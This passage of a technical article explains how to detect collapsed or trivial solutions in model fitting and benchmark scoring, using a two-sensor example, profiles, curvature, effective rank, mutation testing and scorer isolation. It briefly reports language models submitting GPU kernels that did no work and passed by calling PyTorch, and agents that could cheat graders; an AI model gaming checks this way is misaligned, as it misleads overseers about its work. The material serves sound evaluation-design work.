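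A low baseline can be misleading too. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, excluded ten tasks with "false zeros", where the grader never ran and recorded a score of 0. In one task, none of 189 recorded attempts scored above zero, although some transcripts showed the agent had produced the required work. An agent that does nothing would also score 0 on that task. This baseline would look correct, but scoring a good solution would reveal the fault.

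Trivial outputs can also be nonzero. The ReLU shortcut returned its input unchanged, so a baseline of zeros would not have revealed it. Designers need to score every trivial solution they can think of, such as a constant, a copy of the input and an empty file. Grynets and colleagues estimate that running controls and repeats makes an evaluation two to three times as expensive.

### Changing the parameter and watching the output

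A second test, based on the definition of an inert parameter, is to change the parameter, hold everything else fixed and compare the outputs. At the collapsed solution g = 0 and b = 0.1, moving b to 0.6 leaves both sensors reading zero. At the intended solution g = 0.866 and b = 0.5, moving b to 0.6 lowers sensor B's reading at the highest temperature by 0.17. The comparison should use the output rather than the score, because changing the gain at the intended solution would not change D.

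*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this test to GPU kernels that language models write in Triton, a programming language for such kernels. Its procedure, Ghost Replay, first runs the submission normally and records the output. It then replaces the Triton kernel in memory with a function that does nothing and runs the submission again. If the output is the same, the kernel had no part in producing it, and the submission fails.

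One submission for a loss function included a Triton kernel that had no effect on its output, and got its answer by calling PyTorch's existing version. Ghost Replay is designed to detect this. Another submission computed part of a loss in Triton and left the final averaging to PyTorch. Removing that kernel would change the output, so replay alone would not expose the shortcut, but a scan of the code for forbidden calls did. Together, the checks caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. Zang and colleagues do not report how many of these the replay caught.

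A useful component can appear inert in a removal test. KernelGenBench includes operations whose correct output is all zeros, and if the output memory already contains zeros, running a correct kernel gives the same result as running none. Removing one of two identical backup components also changes nothing, although removing both would. If a parameter matters only for some inputs, the test has to include those inputs, just as testing b requires readings at temperatures other than t = 0.

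Designers can apply the same idea to a task by changing its inputs. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) removes KernelBench tasks whose output varies by less than 0.01 across random inputs, along with tasks whose outputs are small or nearly uniform. It also uses a language model to find tasks with redundant computation. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports that the filter for uniformity along any one axis was too strict, because kernels for those tasks had shown no problems, and that some of the language model's judgements were wrong.

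Zhang and colleagues also got false alarms when they searched KernelBench for references with a constant output. With standard inputs alone, the search flagged many untrained deep networks whose outputs differed by no more than rounding error. The outputs of all these networks changed when the researchers rescaled or negated the inputs, which left only the three tasks that always output zero.

### Plotting the best score at each value

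A removal test holds the other parameters still, whereas a profile lets them adjust. To profile b, an analyst fixes it at one value after another, refits everything else each time, and plots the best score:

P(b) = min over g of D(g, b).

When the score comes from a likelihood, statisticians call this the profile likelihood. The table compares the profile with the scores the engineers get when they hold the gain at 1.

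| b | Best D with g free | D with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.417 |

With the gain free, the profile is flat because g = 0 gives a perfect score at every b. It would be flat even if the engineers' search had ended at the intended solution, so a profile can reveal a trivial solution that the search missed. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, recommend also plotting the refitted parameters. Here the plot would show a gain of zero at every b except 0.5, which suggests that the zero gain makes the profile flat.

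A flat profile shows that the score cannot determine a parameter, but it does not prove that the parameter is inert. The gain has a flat profile too, because b = 0.5 gives a perfect score at every gain. The removal test shows whether a parameter has an effect at the solution found. *Viral Lattice Theory* (2025) adds that a profile can look flat because the optimiser failed. If every refit gets stuck at the same poor solution, every value gets the same score.

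Real profiles are rarely exactly flat. Analysts usually give a parameter a 95% confidence interval containing every value whose fit is within 3.84 of the best, measured in units of the noise. If the profile stays below this threshold in one direction, the interval has no end on that side. Wieland and colleagues call the parameter practically non-identifiable if more of the same measurements would close the interval. An exactly flat profile stays flat however many are added. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes that the cutoff for treating a shallow profile as a problem is partly a matter of choice. The threshold of 3.84 is also unreliable in the Davies problem, where the other coefficient may be zero.

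Profiles take a lot of computation because each point requires a new fit. *Parameter identifiability and uncertainty quantification in a delayed within-host HIV dynamical model* profiled two of its seven parameters, refitting the other six at every point. Profiling all seven at 20 values each would take 140 fits, which is feasible for a small model. In a large neural network, designers could profile only a few quantities, such as a gain or a loss weight.

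### Inspecting the curvature

Curvature is cheaper because it needs only derivatives at the solution already found. The curvature of D in one parameter is its second derivative, which measures how sharply the score worsens as that parameter moves away from a minimum. For the two-sensor example,

∂²D/∂g² = (10/3)(0.5 − b)² and ∂²D/∂b² = (10/3)g².

| Solution | Curvature in g | Curvature in b |
|---|---|---|
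| g = 0, b = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| g = 0.866, b = 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, also contains a mixed term, which is zero at both solutions. It is singular at both, meaning that it has a direction of zero curvature, so a program that checks only for singularity would flag both. To distinguish them, the program has to identify which parameter is flat. At the collapsed solution it is the drift correction, which the engineers wanted to find, while at the intended solution it is the gain, whose scale D does not determine.

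Curvature depends on units. If the engineers store the drift correction in thousandths, its curvature at the intended solution falls from 2.5 to 0.0000025, although the correction works as before. Profile-based confidence intervals do not have this weakness. *Driving the Model to Its Limit* points out that a profile also gives global information, which curvature at the best fit cannot provide.

Many programs save time by using the Fisher information, which needs only the first derivatives of the model's output. This can be misleading for nonlinear models. Wieland and colleagues show one practically non-identifiable parameter for which the Fisher information gives a finite confidence interval, hiding the problem, and it makes another look completely flat when it isn't.

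Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, study the second derivatives of the prediction, which the Fisher information approximation discards. Suppose a model predicts θ² and the single measurement is −0.5 because of noise. With half the squared error as the loss, the best fit is θ = 0. The prediction's first derivative, 2θ, is zero there, so the Fisher information is also zero, as if the data did not constrain θ. But the full curvature of the loss is 1, so the data do constrain θ. In an HIV model, Wang and Hao found that ignoring these second derivatives could make the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty wrong by more than a factor of ten.

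If the measurement is exactly 0, even the full curvature at θ = 0 vanishes, but the loss still rises as θ moves away from 0, so θ is not inert. Its estimate is just sensitive to measurement error, and an error of 0.0001 moves it by 0.01. Zero curvature alone does not show that a parameter is inert, but it is a reason to run a removal test or a profile.

### Counting active entries and directions

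A latent code can have hundreds of entries, so researchers use summary counts. A common measure of the activity of entry j is

Aⱼ = variance over inputs x of mⱼ(x),

where mⱼ(x) is the encoder's average value for that entry. An entry counts as active if Aⱼ exceeds a small threshold, often 0.01. This misses an encoder that copies one number into every entry, because all the copies are active. Effective rank detects the copying. If λᵢ is the variance of the codes along their i-th principal direction and pᵢ is its share of the total variance, then

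effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal variance, and 1 when a vector has four entries that are always copies of one number. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, even though no direction has zero variance.

The number of active entries depends on the scale of the codes, but effective rank does not. If the encoder of an ordinary autoencoder divides the codes by 100 and the decoder multiplies them by 100, the reconstruction stays the same, but an entry that had a variance of 1 now has a variance of 0.0001 and counts as inactive. Effective rank does not change, so it can be high even when all the codes lie within a tiny distance of one another, and researchers need to check the total variance as well.

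Pooling codes from different positions can hide a collapse. The hand-tracking model of Yang and colleagues produces a code for each position, meaning each combination of sensor channel and moment. If the code were always 1 at one position and −1 at another, the pooled codes would vary even though none depended on the muscle signal. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring variance and effective rank across recordings at one fixed position.

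An active entry may also carry the wrong information. The *RST* certificate tests for specified information, but it also gives false alarms. Some models that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 images had a failing margin, but a classifier fitted afterwards could still predict the image classes from their codes.

### Relative errors, known properties and known answers

Shrinking both readings does not improve a relative error. Dividing D by the mean square of sensor A's calibrated readings, (14/3)g², gives (5/14)(0.5 − b)². With the drift uncorrected, the relative error is 0.089 whether the gain is 1 or 0.1. At g = 0 it becomes 0/0, which the program has to count as a failure.

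When Agarwal and colleagues rechecked GPU kernels, they calculated each kernel's relative error by dividing the overall size of the error by the overall size of the correct output, and rejected kernels with a relative error of 2% or more. An output of all zeros has a relative error of 100% unless the correct output is also all zeros.

Their check that softmax rows add up to 1 is not enough on its own, because a kernel that ignored its input and wrote 1/393,216 in every position of a row would pass it. On inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, that kernel's relative error would be about 28%, so the relative-error check would reject it.

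Relative error checks can also raise false alarms, mostly when the correct value is close to zero. An early version of the team's check allowed a divisor as small as 10⁻¹², and three correct convolutions seemed to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. In another case, the program had not reset the random seed, so the reference and the kernel received different random weights, and correct kernels showed errors of 140%.

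Tightening a tolerance can also distort the results. A custom kernel may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch's reference program, so long sums can differ slightly because of rounding. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the KernelBench tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. The model's average speed-up rose from 0.90× to 1.25× because the stricter check excluded many tasks with long sums, where its kernels were slow.

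A positive control, meaning a solution already known to be good, helps find such errors. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement mistakes in their work, four of them by running a correct handwritten kernel through the whole procedure. The control has to reach the checker the same way ordinary submissions do. In some AOS-Bench tasks, the reference solution passed because it installed a testing program that the grader needed, while an agent's work failed because the program was missing.

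### Mutating a program or its specification

For a pass-or-fail checker, mutation is the equivalent of moving a parameter. It means making a small deliberate change and running the checker again. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies mutation to programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification alongside the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it.

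One of their examples is a program that should return every element found in both of two lists. Its specification requires that if an element is in the result, it is in both lists. Deleting the lines that add elements makes the program always return an empty list, but Dafny still verifies it. The "if" part is never true, so the specification holds vacuously. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this, because every shared element must then appear in the result.

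MutDafny automates the search with 40 kinds of change. Amaral and colleagues tested it on 794 programs, examined 284 of the surviving changes by hand, and found five weak specifications. Many surviving changes are false alarms because a change may not affect what the program does. For example, replacing x + 0 with x − 0 should survive any specification.

IronSpec, an earlier tool, changes the specification instead. It makes a requirement stricter and checks whether the program still satisfies it. If the program does, that suggests the original requirement was too weak. This can also mislead, since a program may do more than anyone needs. For example, a program that happens to return results in alphabetical order would satisfy a stricter requirement about order, even if its users don't care about it.

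*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has one language model write a specification of eligibility rules and another write a program to match. It uses mutation to find specifications that fail to distinguish altered rules from the originals. Mutation doesn't test whether the program does the intended work, so the paper separately checks for programs that simply call the specification's own test. These would pass even if the specification were perfect.

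### Fixing the scale

The simplest remedy is to remove the freedom that lets the optimiser reach the zero. With g fixed at 1, D becomes (5/3)(0.5 − b)², whose only minimum is at b = 0.5. Normalising an eigenfunction and holding the directions of a sparse autoencoder at length 1 work the same way.

The harm depends on whether the fixed value is right. Wieland and colleagues warn that fixing a parameter in this way usually loses information about the scale of some quantities, which can limit what the model can predict. A wrong value can also distort another parameter. Suppose sensor B responds 10% too strongly and reads 1.1s + 0.5t, but the engineers still hold both gains at 1. The best drift correction is then 0.66 instead of 0.5, because b partly compensates for the wrong gain. D is only 0.004, so the mistake is hard to detect from the score.

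Fixing one scale does not exclude every trivial solution. In blind deblurring, for example, the no-blur solution satisfies the rule that the kernel's weights add up to 1.

### Charging for the zero

If the gain has to stay adjustable, the designers can add a cost for moving it away from 1:

(5/3)g²(0.5 − b)² + μ(1 − g)²,

where μ is positive. At a stationary point both derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to b is zero only if g = 0 or b = 0.5. At g = 0, however, the derivative with respect to g is −2μ, so this is no longer a place where gradient descent can stop. At b = 0.5 the derivative with respect to g is zero only at g = 1. The intended solution is therefore the only stationary point.

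The size of μ still matters. If each sensor adds noise with variance 0.01, this adds 0.02g² to the expected disagreement, which pulls the gain down. The table gives the best gain both at the start, when the search has not yet corrected the drift, and at the end.

| μ | Best gain at b = 0 | Best gain at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

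With μ = 0.01, the search may first shrink the gain to about 0.02. Because the gradient with respect to b is proportional to g², the drift correction then moves about 2,000 times more slowly than at g = 1. Even when the search finishes, the sensors show a third of the true signal. A large μ avoids this but effectively fixes the gain at 1, which carries the same risk if 1 is wrong.

Penalising zero does harm when zero is the right answer. Suppose the data are constant, and an analyst fits the regression that allows for a jump, adding a penalty of 0.1(1 − a)² to keep the size of the jump, a, away from zero. The optimiser can reduce the penalty to zero by setting a to 1 and placing the jump beyond the last data point. The size of the jump then no longer affects the fit, so the remedy has made a different parameter inert. If the analyst prevents this by requiring at least a tenth of the points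 on each side of the jump, the best fit has a jump of about 0.53, even though the data have none.

VICReg's variance term and the minimum divergence for latent codes work similarly, but an encoder can meet the minimum divergence without sending any information.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

In the two-sensor example, the gain multiplies the readings before the program compares them, which lets the optimiser alter the measurement. The engineers could instead compare the readings before applying the gain. The score would then be (5/3)(0.5 − b)² whatever the gain was, so they would have to determine the gain in some other way.

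With AI agents, separation means keeping the agent away from the scoring program and the test data. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives agents scientific machine-learning tasks and hides the test data from them. A separate agent calculates the scores with a standard program rather than the first agent's code, and an auditing agent reads the record of each attempt for signs of cheating. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) reviews trial runs before adding a task and redesigns the task if, for example, the scoring script has leaked into the agent's workspace.

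Separating the optimiser from the scorer stops it from tampering with the scorer, but does not correct a bad formula. A search that receives only the value of D can still find g = 0. The two kernels that passed the softmax check with wrong answers had not altered the checker either.

Hiding information can also make legitimate optimisation harder. Zhang and colleagues let models see the dimensions of KernelBench's test inputs because fast kernels depend on them. In one task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels, which the compiler could optimise in advance, and achieved a 2.2× speed-up.

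Stricter checking can also reject valid work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 recorded failures and found 16 in which the checker had done this. Some answers did not match the expected text exactly, and some agents had reached the goal by a route that the checker did not accept.

### Requiring a solution that beats every collapsed one

Designers can sometimes prove that a collapsed solution is never the best one. Yang and colleagues do this in Corollary D.2 of their paper for their hand-tracking model, which reconstructs hidden parts of a muscle signal from a code. A collapsed code contains nothing about the signal, so the decoder can only guess from the position of the hidden part and similar information. They derive a minimum loss for all such guesses.

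Take two independent targets, a and a′, with the same position and the same parts hidden. Let ρ be the reconstruction loss for an error of a given size, and let c be any guess. Because ρ is convex and symmetric,

ρ((a − a′)/2) ≤ ½ρ(a − c) + ½ρ(a′ − c).

Averaged over many pairs, the right-hand side is the expected loss of the guess. The average of the left-hand side, B, therefore cannot exceed the expected loss of any guess that ignores the signal. If reconstruction has weight λ and the other terms of the objective cannot be negative, the objective is at least λB for every collapsed solution. If the model can reach a solution with a value below λB, no collapsed solution is the global minimum.

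In the small example where the target is −1 or 1, two random targets differ half the time. When they do, half their difference is 1 or −1, which gives a loss of 0.5, so B = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The solution w = θ = 1 has a loss of zero, so the condition holds. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the best constant guess has a loss of 0.5. A model with a loss of 0.3 would fail the test even though it beats every collapsed solution.

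The original D cannot meet a condition of this kind, because no solution scores lower than the collapsed one, which scores 0. Adding μ(1 − g)² raises the score at g = 0 to μ, while the intended solution still scores 0. With noise of variance 0.01 and μ = 0.01, the best solution scores about 0.0067, below the 0.01 at g = 0, so the condition still holds. But the gain at that solution is 0.33, so ruling out an exact zero does not guarantee useful readings.

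Even when the condition holds, training can stop at a collapsed point such as w = θ = 0. Yang and colleagues had not yet measured B and the reconstruction loss for their trained encoder, so they had not confirmed that it meets the condition.

They retrained the model without its explicit penalties on low variance and on correlated entries. The average joint-angle errors on the three tests were 6.94°, 9.02° and 9.47°, compared with 6.91°, 9.04° and 9.36° for the full model. Those penalties were therefore not essential for tracking, but the model kept its other safeguards, so the experiment does not show which safeguard prevented collapse.
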